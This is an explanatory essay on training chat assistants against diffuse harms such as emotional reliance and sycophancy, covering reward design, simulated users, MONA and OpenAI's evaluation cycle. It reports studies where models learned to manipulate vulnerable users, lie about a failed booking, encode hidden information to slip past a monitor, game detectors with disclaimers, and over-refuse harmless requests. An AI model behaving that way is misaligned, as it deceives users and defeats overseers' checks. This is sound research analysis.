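For an additive harm, considering more people doesn't change which reply is better. If reassurance benefits every user by 0.03 and harms every user by 0.02, a million such replies do 30,000 units of good and 20,000 of harm. Considering the total may help a judge who would otherwise round 0.02 down to zero, but a judge who multiplies only the harm by a million would reject almost any reply.

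The question itself can be misleading for a frequency-dependent harm. In the earlier housing example, the harm would be 0.25 per couple whether everyone heard "buy" or everyone heard "rent". Both answers get the same penalty, so the judge's scores can't correct a model that says "buy" too often.

The judge would probably prefer a reply that explains both options, because that reply would be safe to give to everyone. But when users need a recommendation, the judge should estimate the marginal harm described earlier, which here is the harm from slightly more people being told "buy".

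Harms that depend on a user's history raise a similar problem. Some of the 1,000 people who send the quarrel message are asking for the first time, and others have asked every week for a year. Unless the conversation or the assistant's memory shows how often a person has asked before, the judge can only choose a reply that works reasonably well across all 1,000.

### Harms too small to simulate

Simulating outcomes could avoid slow trials, but if a harm is diffuse, the difference between two replies may be too small to appear in a simulation of one user. Suppose undue reassurance raises the chance of losing a friend within a year from 10% to 10.1%. If the evaluator sees one simulated year for each reply, any difference between the outcomes will almost always be due to chance. Detecting the effect at the usual statistical standard would take about 1.4 million simulated years for each reply.

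Running that many simulations would remove the noise but not any error in the simulator. If the world model treats reassurance as harmless, 1.4 million simulated years will show no harm. If it was trained on many articles about lonely chatbot users, it may exaggerate the harm. Trials of repeated chatbot use have had conflicting results, so a language model has had little reliable evidence to learn from.

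Simulating a year of weekly reassurance would produce a larger difference than changing one reply, so the developer could detect it with fewer runs. That still wouldn't show whether the simulator was accurate. To check, the developer could have it predict the results of trials that weren't in its training data. If it predicted those well, the developer could use it to choose which behaviours to test next. Using it to set a penalty of 0.02 would require far greater accuracy.

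### Telling the judge what the developer has measured

A developer who has measured a harm could describe it to the judge, so that the judge doesn't have to imagine it. Anthropic says that the specific guidelines it gives Claude can similarly draw on patterns across many interactions that "individual conversations may not reveal".

In the quarrel example, the verdict depends on how many of the 1,000 senders are withdrawing from their friends. If the judge estimates 50, it will conclude that the reply does more harm than good. If the true number is 3, the benefits are 29.9 units and the harms are 3, so the judge should approve the reply. The harms and benefits are equal at about 29 senders. A count from deployment logs would therefore help the judge much more than a general reminder to consider everyone.

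When a harm is additive and a classifier can recognise the behaviour, telling the judge the estimated harm may be worse than leaving it out. A judge that scores replies in whole numbers from 1 to 10 can't subtract 0.02. If it takes off a full point instead, the penalty is 50 times what it should be. It would be better to subtract the measured amount separately, as described earlier.

An estimate is more useful to the judge when it depends on details in the conversation. Suppose a trial finds that reassurance harms people who have stopped seeing friends but not others. A judge given this result could look for signs of withdrawal in the transcript and penalize reassurance only in those cases. Without it, the judge might penalize every reassuring reply equally.

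For frequency-dependent harms, the judge needs to know the current share of responses that give each answer. For history-dependent harms, it needs the user's record, such as the number of validating replies the user received in the past month.

Before training, the developer should check that the judge uses these numbers correctly. It could show the judge the same housing advice several times, changing only the stated share of couples who hear "buy". The score for "buy" relative to "rent" should rise when the stated share is below half and fall when it is above, in line with the marginal harm. If the judge gives "buy" the same penalty whenever its input includes a warning about homogenization, the developer should calculate the adjustment separately.

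## Rewards over whole conversations and over weeks

Scoring one reply at a time treats each reply as a separate event, however well informed the judge is. But a student who has every algebra problem worked out for them loses practice because of all the replies together. To train against that loss directly, a developer can score a longer stretch of use, such as a conversation or a month, and share the score among the replies in it.

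### Training with a simulated user

Reinforcement learning needs many conversations with the current version of the model, so developers often have a second language model play the user. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes one version of this approach, called *multi-turn RL*. The researchers train a user simulator and then freeze it. The assistant holds a group of complete conversations with the simulator about the same task. Each conversation receives a reward, and GRPO compares the conversations as it would single responses. Training changes only the probabilities of the assistant's words, and the simulated user's messages serve as context.

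The algorithm also has to divide the credit among the turns. The simplest rule gives every turn the same amount, so one bad reply in a ten-reply conversation makes all ten less probable. *UserRL* (2025) describes several alternatives, including *reward-to-go*, which gives each turn its own reward plus the discounted rewards of the turns after it. If three replies earn 0, 0 and −1, and each step back reduces the credit by a tenth, the replies get −0.81, −0.9 and −1.

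Reward-to-go suits a history-dependent harm because it assigns an early validating reply some of the blame for the damage that later replies do. It also blames early replies that had nothing to do with the damage. These errors tend to average out over many conversations, but a very large number may be needed when the harm is small.

### Scoring how the user feels

In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to handle emotional conversations. Their simulator plays an upset or wary user and updates two scores from 0 to 100 after each reply. One measures the strength of the user's negative emotions, and the other measures how willing the user is to trust the model and keep talking to it. The conversation lasts at most eight turns, and its reward depends equally on the two final scores.

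The changes along the way show which replies helped. Zhu and colleagues define a turn's improvement as the average of the fall in negative emotion and the rise in trust, divided by 100. They then calculate:

credit for a turn = conversation's advantage + 15 × (turn's improvement − average improvement)

Suppose a conversation has an advantage of +0.5 and its three replies bring improvements of 0.10, −0.02 and 0.04. The average improvement is 0.04, so the replies' credits are adjusted by +0.9, −0.9 and 0, which gives 1.4, −0.4 and 0.5. Training makes the second reply less probable even though the conversation went well. The adjustments add up to zero, so they move credit between replies without changing the conversation's overall score.

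On held-out scenarios, this training raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter model from −22.4 to +22.4, where 100 is a realistic good outcome and −100 a clear failure. Without the turn-by-turn credit, the score reached only −4.9. With a simulator from another company, the score rose from −23.7 to +16.6, so the model had not merely learned the habits of one simulated user.

These numbers show that credit-sharing works, but the reward may make some diffuse harms worse. Half of the reward depends on the user's relationship with the model, and no part of it penalizes reliance. In the quarrel case, a conversation that left the user calmer and more inclined to confide in the assistant than in friends could earn the maximum reward. *EmoLLM* (2026) similarly rewards the emotional course that the model predicts for a simulated user. Rewarding a user's mood at the end of a conversation has much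 the same weakness as rewarding a thumbs-up.

Training on longer conversations doesn't fix a faulty reward model either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained a counselling model on conversations in which it wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The model exploited some of the same weaknesses in the reward model as it had when trained on single turns, for example by asking several questions in one reply.

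### Scoring what the user can do alone

A tutor's reward can measure reliance more directly, by testing the student after the tutoring ends. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) trained tutors called Eduardo this way in *The Assistance Dilemma*. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, played the student. It was not told to act confused, so its mistakes in mathematics were real.

An earlier method had tested the student on the problem just discussed, with the tutor's words still visible. The easiest way to raise the reward was to give away the answer. Macina and colleagues instead set the student a new problem with the same structure and hid everything the tutor had written. Only the student's own side of the conversation could help. They compared the student's success rate with its rate before the lesson:

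learning gain = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A student who improves from 40% to 70% has a gain of 0.5, which is the 30-point improvement divided by the 60 points the student could have gained. If the student gets worse, the gain is just the change in score, without the division. The tutor's reward is the gain minus a deduction for length, provided that another model finds no factual errors and no point at which the tutor gave away the solution. Otherwise the tutor gets a fixed penalty.

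To see what each part contributed, the researchers removed one at a time from the training of a 4-billion-parameter tutor:

| Training | Learning gain | Solution handed over | Beats human teacher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No penalty for errors or handing over solutions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

A separate reward model for teaching quality scored the comparisons with human teachers. The learning gain hardly changed between versions, although one tutor gave away the solution twice as often as another. Hiding the tutor's words removed the benefit of giving away answers but added no penalty for it. Macina and colleagues conclude that training does not remove a behaviour that carries no penalty. They acknowledge that each version in the table comes from a single training run.

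The student's gains were also an insensitive measure of the tutor's effect. Other tutors that gave the solution in 83% to 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14, so much of the gain probably came from the student's own attempts. A measure like this could easily miss a diffuse harm to learning.

The largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, learned some good habits that no part of the reward covered. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its teaching moves. But the reward, which measured independence at the end of a lesson, trained it to stop assigning independent work completely, a habit that builds independence over a term. Good teachers withdraw their help as a student improves, which helps the student over many problems, but each training conversation covered only one.

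### Weighing harm against interruptions

A reward can also limit how often a system steps in to protect a user. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, trained a monitor that watches a conversation and can instruct the assistant to respond differently. Its reward gives equal weight to two goals:

reward = ½ × (1 − harm) + ½ × intervention score

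A classifier rates the harm of the whole conversation between 0 and 1. If the user's goal is harmless, the intervention score is 1 if the monitor never intervenes, and otherwise 0.3 times the share of turns in which it stayed silent. If the goal is malicious, the score is 0 for no interventions and 1 for one or two, and it drops by 0.3 for each further intervention. The monitor is not told whether the goal is malicious, so it has to infer this from the conversation.

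A developer could use a similar reward to train a monitor that notices growing dependence and has the assistant suggest calling a friend, but the weights would need to be very different. In a harmless five-turn conversation, the first intervention lowers the intervention score from 1 to 0.24. It is worthwhile only if it reduces the harm by more than 0.76, so a harm of 0.02 would never justify it. The developer would have to estimate how much an unnecessary suggestion annoys people, which may also be very small. A monthly limit on suggestions might make more sense than a limit per conversation, since people who welcome a suggestion once could find it tiresome every evening.

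### A test with users who drift towards dependence

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to test models rather than train them. It examined whether assistants encourage people to treat a chatbot as a friend, partner or substitute for human company. Claude Sonnet 4 played four adults, including a student revising for an exam and a recently widowed retiree. Each began with an ordinary request.

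The simulated user then escalated in one of three ways: treating the chatbot as a person, becoming attached to it, or depending on it for decisions and company. The instructions had early, middle and late stages; for attachment, the user first expressed more appreciation than the chatbot's usefulness would explain, then claimed a genuine connection, and finally treated the relationship as one of the most important in their life. In another condition, the user escalated in all three ways at once. In the control condition, the same four people chatted without escalating.

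Singh and colleagues ran each combination five times on eight models, producing 800 conversations of up to 12 turns. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 3 on several signals, where 0 meant keeping a boundary and 3 meant actively reinforcing the behaviour. When users escalated on all three lines, the overall score rose significantly above the control for six of the eight models. The increases ranged from 0.24 for GPT-5 to 0.85 for Gemini 3 Flash. The two Claude models showed no significant increase.

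The primary judge was also Claude Sonnet 4, so it could have favoured models from the same company. A second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order, which makes this less worrying. But GPT-5.2 rarely gave a score of 0, and only four models showed a significant increase by its scores. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the effect sizes. No people rated the conversations.

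For most of the models, scores rose as the conversation went on. Singh and colleagues suspect that the models drifted as each accepted step became the basis for the next. But the users' messages also became more extreme, and the control condition cannot separate the two explanations. Another condition could, by sending a late-stage message at the start of a conversation. If the model resisted the message there but accepted it at turn 10, the conversation history would be the likely cause.

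CoMPASS would make a poor training environment without changes. Its simulated user has instructions to keep escalating no matter what the assistant writes, and never to gain any real insight from the replies. This is useful for a stress test, but a reply that would help a real person reconnect with a friend could not help the simulated user. So the reward would have to come entirely from the judge, and a model could score well by being cold to anyone who mentioned loneliness.

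### How closely simulated users match real ones

The evidence that simulated users resemble real ones is mixed, and it mostly covers short conversations. Zhu and colleagues collected more than 4,000 human judgements of which model handled a scenario better. The human ranking of models correlated at 0.82 with the ranking from their main simulator and at 0.70 with the ranking from a second one. But each simulator overrated the model it was built on, and both rated Google's Gemini models lower than people did. Even if a simulator ranks 15 very different models much as people do, it may not detect a slight increase in reassurance.

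Simulated users may also disclose too much. *UserProxyBench* (2026) examined simulated users who disclosed more than their instructions allowed. In tasks the assistant completed successfully, it asked an average of 0.26 fewer questions when the user over-disclosed, and it received the same reward. Training on such conversations could teach an assistant not to ask questions. That would matter in the quarrel case, where a real user may not mention having stopped seeing friends unless asked. The benchmark measures whether simulated users follow their instructions, not whether they behave like real people.

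The problems probably get worse over longer periods. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained simulators to stay in character, which substantially reduced contradictions within a conversation. But a real person who uses an assistant for a year may change jobs, goals and friends. According to Mitchell and colleagues, most simulators cover only a few sessions, and their scenarios become unrealistic over longer periods. They also say that simulators cannot reveal risks absent from their training data. Those risks could include the effects of habits that nobody has yet had for long.

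### Rewards from what happens later

A developer can wait and measure long-term effects instead of simulating them. For example, it could ask a random sample of users a month later whether they regret following the assistant's advice. Anderson and colleagues propose an opt-in mode that rewards outcomes such as reduced regret and sustained progress towards a user's goals. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest using long-term measures of well-being as rewards or constraints. Neither group has tested its proposal by training a model.

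Few users will answer a survey, but training needs a score for every conversation. The developer could train a model to predict the user's later survey answer from the conversation, and use that prediction as the reward, as a surrogate for the real answer.

A surrogate built from ordinary logs can be badly misleading. People going through a divorce may report low well-being a month later whatever the assistant writes. A model trained on their answers would learn that talk of divorce predicts a bad outcome, and reinforcement learning could then reward the assistant for changing the subject. To avoid this, the developer needs to compare people randomly assigned to different versions of the assistant, so that the surrogate reflects the assistant's effect.

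Suppose several such trials show that each one-percentage-point drop in the share of users who contact a friend in the first week is followed by a rise in loneliness of 0.01 standard deviations six months later. If a new version reduces that share by three points, the developer can predict a rise of 0.03 without waiting six months. The prediction fails if the new version harms people in another way. In the sycophancy trial described earlier, people became less satisfied with their social lives even though the time they spent with others did not change significantly. A surrogate that counted contacts would probably have missed this decline.

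Return visits are the easiest later outcome to record but one of the worst to reward. A user may come back because the last answer helped or because they can no longer decide anything without asking, and another may stay away because the assistant solved the problem. What users do when they return is more informative. A student who brings harder problems each week is probably learning, while one who keeps bringing the same kind may not be.

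### Google's experiments with advertisements

Companies faced this problem with *recommender systems*, which choose the videos, posts or advertisements that each user sees, long before they faced it with chat assistants. Mitchell and colleagues note that systems optimized for immediate engagement can encourage addictive use and harm long-term well-being. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes one of the best-documented attempts to change such an objective, made in Google's search advertising.

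Showing more ads usually raises revenue immediately. But if the ads are poor, users learn to ignore them and then click less on good ones too. The Google researchers called this *ads blindness*, and the opposite change *ads sightedness*. An ordinary A/B test doesn't separate the immediate effect of the extra ads from this slower change in users.

To separate them, the researchers showed two randomly chosen groups different advertisements for a period and then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what people had learned. In a second design, they compared people who received the experimental treatment every day with people newly assigned to it each day. Both groups saw the same kind of advertisements on the day of measurement, but only the first group had been seeing them for long. This let the researchers track learning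 while an experiment was still running.

Suppose extra advertisements raise revenue by 3% immediately, but a follow-up period shows that users have learned to click 4% less. Long-run revenue is then 1.03 × 0.96 = 0.989 times its original level, a loss of about 1%. These figures are invented, but Google did find that users learn from the advertisements they see. Users became more likely to click in future when advertisements were relevant and led to good pages, and less likely when they weren't.

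The researchers used these results to build a model that predicted a change's long-term effect from short-term measures. Google then gave quality more weight in the auction that decides which advertisements appear, and halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages. The researchers argued that such changes could leave a business as well off or better off in the long run.

This shows that a company can measure slow changes in its users and revise its objective to match, which is encouraging for history-dependent harms. Doing the same for chat assistants is harder. Google could observe clicks in its own logs, but loneliness mostly occurs outside an assistant's logs. Google also had a financial reason to prevent ads blindness, whereas a company may earn more if users grow dependent on its assistant.

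### A reason to change the user

Ads sightedness is itself a change in people, and it happened to be profitable. The main objection to long-term rewards is that if later scores depend on what a user is like by then, training can favour an assistant that changes the user into someone who gives higher scores.

Suppose a user rates an assistant's advice once a month for six months. Good advice earns a 7 each time, for a total of 42. Now suppose the assistant instead spends the first month persuading the user that their friends' opinions are worthless. The user finds this unpleasant and gives it a 5, but then has nobody else to compare the assistant with and gives it an 8 each month after, for a total of 45. Training to maximize only the first month's rating would favor the good advice, while training to maximize the six-month total would favor the manipulation.

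In a formal study of this problem, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues showed that methods which treat preferences as fixed can implicitly reward a system for influencing those preferences. They also compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, such as those the person had at the start. Every one either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious. A rule against all influence would be far too cautious for a tutor, since Eduardo's reward is meant to change what the student can do.

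In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behaved well with everybody else, so an average over all users would have looked fine. Filtering the training data with another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

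The users in that study were simulated, and the models earned approval directly rather than by reshaping someone over months. The evidence on rewards that span months is still mostly theoretical. But later work suggests that an assistant could be capable of reshaping a user. Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 mathematical model by Kartik Chandra and colleagues in which sustained sycophancy can lead even an ideally rational user into a spiral of false beliefs.

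### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

One response is to remove the incentive by never rewarding a reply for what happens after it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine this with a judge who thinks ahead. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary RL chooses each action to maximize its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

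MONA reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be in future, and must not depend on what happens afterwards. In the six-month example, persuading the user to distrust their friends loses the system two points in the first month, and the higher ratings in later months no longer offset that loss. The persuasion would be worthwhile only if the overseer approved of it.

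Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to win the overseer's approval for the current step, even by dishonest means. Their guarantee also covers only the incentives created by the training reward, so a model could still manipulate people for other reasons, such as habits from earlier training.

In one of their experiments, a model reviewed loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary RL, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant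 and doubtfully for an English one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decision. MONA prevented the encoding without anyone having to detect it, because it did not reward the first step for the success of the second.

The researchers then tried basing the approval on outcomes. They had a frozen copy of the model complete the task after the first step and used the result as the approval, and the smuggling came back. This is a problem for most of the rewards in this section, because follow-up surveys, return visits and observed surrogates all depend on what happened to the user. Farquhar and colleagues make the same criticism of hindsight feedback, although they accept that it may help with sycophancy in single replies.

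A developer could still use what it has learned from past trials. An overseer who knows that reassurance harms isolated people can disapprove of it in the current conversation, without seeing how this user fares. For a history-dependent harm, the overseer must include the whole marginal harm in that judgement, because MONA will not penalise the current action for damage that occurs later. But if the developer keeps revising the overseer's guidance to match the latest outcomes, some of the incentive to change users may gradually return.

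Training with MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts first took for a mistake. Similarly, an assistant trained with MONA would not learn an unusual way of helping people out of loneliness unless somebody could see in advance why it should work. A compromise is to count rewards over a few steps before relying on approval. In a simple simulated world, counting rewards over more steps tended to improve performance but made cheating more likely. In their 2025 paper, Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of the time.

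For diffuse harms, the more serious limitation is that MONA depends on judging single steps well. Farquhar and colleagues say that it cannot solve sycophancy in individual replies. An overseer who cannot see a harm of 0.02 in one reassuring reply will approve every such reply, and the total harm will grow as before. MONA works better when the overseer knows something that the reward doesn't capture. Eduardo's tutor stopped assigning independent work because the benefit came after the end of each training conversation. A teacher acting as overseer could have approved of the independent work straight away.

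## What happens when the harm measure becomes a training target

Every reward described so far depends on some measure of harm, such as a classifier's score or an overseer's judgement. Once a developer trains against that measure, the measured harm can fall while the actual harm continues. The model can also get worse in ways nobody measures, such as by responding coldly or refusing harmless requests. Even if training works as planned, some users may object that the behaviour it removed was never harmful.

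### One full cycle at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives figures for a complete cycle in which OpenAI defined a pattern, counted it, trained against it and measured it again. It covers psychosis and mania, self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. Emotional reliance is the closest of these to a diffuse harm.

The cycle began with a detailed guide, which OpenAI calls a taxonomy. It describes good and bad replies and distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as signs that a user has become attached to the model alone and is neglecting other people, their health or their duties. More than 170 clinicians supported the wider project, for example by writing ideal responses or rating the model's own.

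OpenAI then estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence on general-purpose AI, cites both figures. It also converts another of OpenAI's rates into a number of people, which implies about 700 million weekly users, so 0.15% is roughly a million people.

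The two rates together suggest that the signs recur in the same people. If the average user sends 25 messages a week, the flagged users had about five flagged messages each.

OpenAI trained the updated version of GPT-5, released on 3 October, to encourage users' relationships with other people. In OpenAI's example, a user says they would rather talk to AIs like ChatGPT than to real people. The model thanks them, explains that it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

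OpenAI compared the new model's replies with those of older models in three ways. Language models graded the automated test, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Replies compared | Graded by | Older model | Result for emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | Not stated | GPT-5, August version | About 80% fewer replies that fell short of the guide |
| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations | Language models | GPT-5, August version | Acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6% |
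| 507 replies in difficult conversations | Clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |

These improvements are large, but they are all in what the model writes. OpenAI published only one estimate of how many users were attached, so its figures do not show whether attachment fell.

The automated result probably also exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two equally good models each fail on a different, random 10% of prompts. On a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first model will fail every prompt and the second will fail about 10%, so the second will seem far better. OpenAI cautions that error rates on the test do not represent ordinary traffic.

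The clinicians' ratings are the best evidence that the replies improved, since they do not rely on an automated grader. But clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time across the three subjects. If half the replies were acceptable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. The clinicians also compared the new model with GPT-4o instead of the August version, so it is unclear how much of the difference between 42% and 80% comes from the graders and how much from the older model.

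Outside researchers could help settle these questions, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they have limited access to real conversations. OpenAI also warns that its future measurements may not be comparable to past ones, because its definitions and tools keep changing. A developer can partly solve this by also applying each new definition to old conversations, as OpenAI did when it ran its new tests on the August model.

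### How the score can improve while the harm continues

A detector recognises a behaviour by its usual signs, and training can remove the signs without removing the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues found that their automated grader sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with identical advice because one included a phrase such as "but you know best". If a developer trained against that grader, the model could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

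Suppose 10% of an assistant's replies contain undue reassurance, and one in ten of these also contains a disclaimer like "you know best". The detector catches 90% of the plain ones and only 20% of those with a disclaimer. The reward model slightly favours reassurance, by 0.02 points, and the developer deducts 0.04 points for each flagged reply. The formula from Shapira and colleagues, in which training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(βr), then gives these results:

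| | Before training | β = 100 | β = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that the detector flags | 8.3% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Replies with undue reassurance | 10.0% | 5.4% | 11.2% |

With the weaker training, the flags fall by 71% but reassurance by only 46%, so the developer gets some benefit but overestimates it. With the stronger training, the flags fall by almost as much, but reassurance becomes more common than at the start. Nearly all of it now comes with a disclaimer. The average penalty on those replies is 0.008 points, less than the 0.02 they gain from the reward model.

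The usual correction for classifier error would not reveal this if the developer used the old error rates. The detector caught 83% of reassuring replies before training but now catches only 22%. Using the old rates, the developer would estimate that 3% of the new replies contain reassurance, which is too low.

In one of Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, an assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder for a filter to recognise as harmful.

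In two other tasks, involving emotional support and political questions, the filter removed many of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that passed. This suggests that filtering may not work well against diffuse harms, since nearly every example of a diffuse harm is borderline or milder.

Williams and colleagues also mixed standard safety data into the training set, as much as 75% of the examples. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the emotional support task, but it improved the models' scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

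### Training against a detector inside the model

Some detectors read a model's internal activity instead of its text. These might be harder to fool, because rewording a reply does not necessarily change the activity behind it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to such detectors when researchers train models against them.

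One experiment trained two small models, Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B with its refusals removed, to stop giving harmful answers. Each detector's score was how often it ranked a random harmful answer above a random safe one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

The result depended on how the detector's score entered training. In one method from earlier research, training could lower the score by directly changing the internal activity the detector read. The original detector's accuracy fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 training updates. After 400 updates on Mistral, it was 0.30, so the detector usually rated harmful answers as safer than safe ones.

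Fel and colleagues also tried using the score only as a reward for the model's text. With this method, the original detector kept an accuracy of 0.84 to 0.86. Their preferred version calculated the reward from a frozen copy of the original model, so training could not change how the copy represented harm. This version reduced average harmfulness from about 0.7 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for the first method.

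Even where the original detector failed, a new one fitted to the trained model reached 0.84 to 0.86. The model still contained information about harm that the old detector could no longer pick up. This suggests that developers should refit their detectors after training. However, each figure comes from a single run, and the harms tested were much more obvious than slight over-validation.

Another experiment by Fel and colleagues is closer to a diffuse harm. They trained models on preference data that made the models more sycophantic, even though very few of the examples looked sycophantic on their own. Removing suspicious examples or penalizing individual answers did not help. They instead penalized the model when its preference for one answer over another depended on its internal representation of sycophancy. Sycophancy then stopped increasing, and the models kept the other benefits of the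 training.

Penalizing the internal representation of sycophancy worked on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. This method may suit harms that come from a faint pattern across a whole dataset, because nobody has to identify the bad examples. But it requires knowing which pattern to look for, since the researchers had to find the representation of sycophancy before they could penalize it.

### Checks that training has not touched

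The simplest safeguard is to keep a second detector that never affects training. If flags from the training detector fall by 70% but flags from the second fall by only 10%, the model has probably learned to avoid the training detector's cues. The second detector needs to work differently from the first, because if the developer builds both from the same guide and labelled examples, a disclaimer that gets past one will probably get past the other.

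New human labels can reveal blind spots that all the detectors share. The labellers should read replies from the newly trained model, including many that no detector flagged. In the disclaimer example, about 36 of every 400 unflagged replies would contain undue reassurance after the stronger training, compared with about 2 if the detector still worked as well as before. A few hundred labels would therefore expose the problem, as long as people can recognise the behaviour. They don't need to be able to judge how much harm one instance does.

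A random sample of that size would probably contain no examples of anything as rare as the attachment that OpenAI measured. The developer would have to sample more heavily from conversations where attachment is more likely, such as those about loneliness or relationships, and then adjust the results for the oversampling.

Neither check shows whether users are better off. To measure that, the developer needs outcomes from outside the transcript. OpenAI could have released its October update to two randomly chosen groups a few weeks apart. Before the second group received it, OpenAI could have asked both groups how much time they spent with friends and how lonely they felt, then compared the answers. A model can't easily improve these survey results by rewording its replies, although users who like the new wording may answer more cheerfully.

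### Over-correction

Penalizing a model for harm can make it less helpful to people it was not harming. In their experiments with internal detectors, Fel and colleagues tested their models on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Before training, both models refused 2% of these requests. After training, the models trained with a reward from the frozen copy refused 14–20%, compared with 2–10% for the method that let training change the internal activity.

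The true drop in harmless requests answered was probably larger. The researchers considered only versions that answered at least 80% of the harmless requests, and the Mistral version they chose answered exactly 80%. It answered only 67% of other harmless requests that had played no part in the choice. Some of that difference arose because the new requests were harder. The original model answered 98% of the first set and 91% of the second. But choosing versions by a score is a mild form of training on it, so a developer should also keep some tests out of that choice.

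Longer training produced long moralizing passages or repeated refusals. The detector gave these low scores for harm, so nothing in the reward discouraged them.

Training against sycophancy can go wrong in a similar way, by teaching a model to ignore users who are right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this with 1,000 questions that models had initially answered wrongly. When a user then suggested the right answer, models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy examples accepted it only 27.4–46.7% of the time. Models trained with the paper's own method, which trains the reasoning that comes before an answer, accepted it 64.8–79.6% of the time.

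Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models that gave in less to users also tended to revise their answers less when given good information. The correlation was 0.90 among openly available models. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) offers the possible explanation that the two behaviours partly use the same components inside the model. Even training aimed at improving both often ran into the trade-off.

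*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that sycophancy and self-correction rise and fall together when a test's short reply limit stops a model from finishing its reasoning. With enough room to reason, the two no longer move together, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. The trade-off between reducing sycophancy and preserving self-correction may therefore be weaker in real use than in tests that demand short answers, though evidence from inside the models suggests that it won't disappear completely.

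A developer should measure both how often a model gives up right answers when challenged and how often it corrects wrong ones. For example, a model might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Users challenge every answer, and the model gives up 10% of its right answers and corrects 50% of its wrong ones. It loses 8 right answers and gains 10, so it finishes with 82. If training halves both rates, the model's sycophancy halves, but it loses 4 right answers and gains 5, so it finishes with 81.

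In emotional conversations, over-correction might appear as coldness or advice to see a therapist after one bad day at work. Both are harder to count than wrong answers. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough of the rare conversations that matter. Neither of its October documents reports how often the new model warned or redirected people who did not need it.

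A later OpenAI report on recognising risks that emerge over time includes a check of this kind, which found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without a feature called safety summaries. This is reassuring about ordinary conversations but is weak evidence about small groups. If 0.15% of users all preferred the old replies and everyone else was indifferent, users overall would choose the old replies 50.075% of the time, which no ordinary test would distinguish from an even split.

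To prevent over-correction, a developer can match each harmful case in training with a similar harmless one and penalize unnecessary warnings as well as harmful replies. The developer can also define the harm more narrowly. Anderson and colleagues distinguish emotional support from endorsement of what the user believes or plans. In the quarrel case, an assistant can be kind about the user's distress without agreeing that other people cannot be trusted. A classifier that uses this distinction would penalize only the agreement.

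### Who decides what counts as harm

Better measurement cannot settle every dispute, because people disagree about which outcomes are bad. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system in ChatGPT that could switch models when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. After strong reactions from users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the switch applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI saw the switch as extra care, but a user who had chosen a particular model could reasonably see it as interference.

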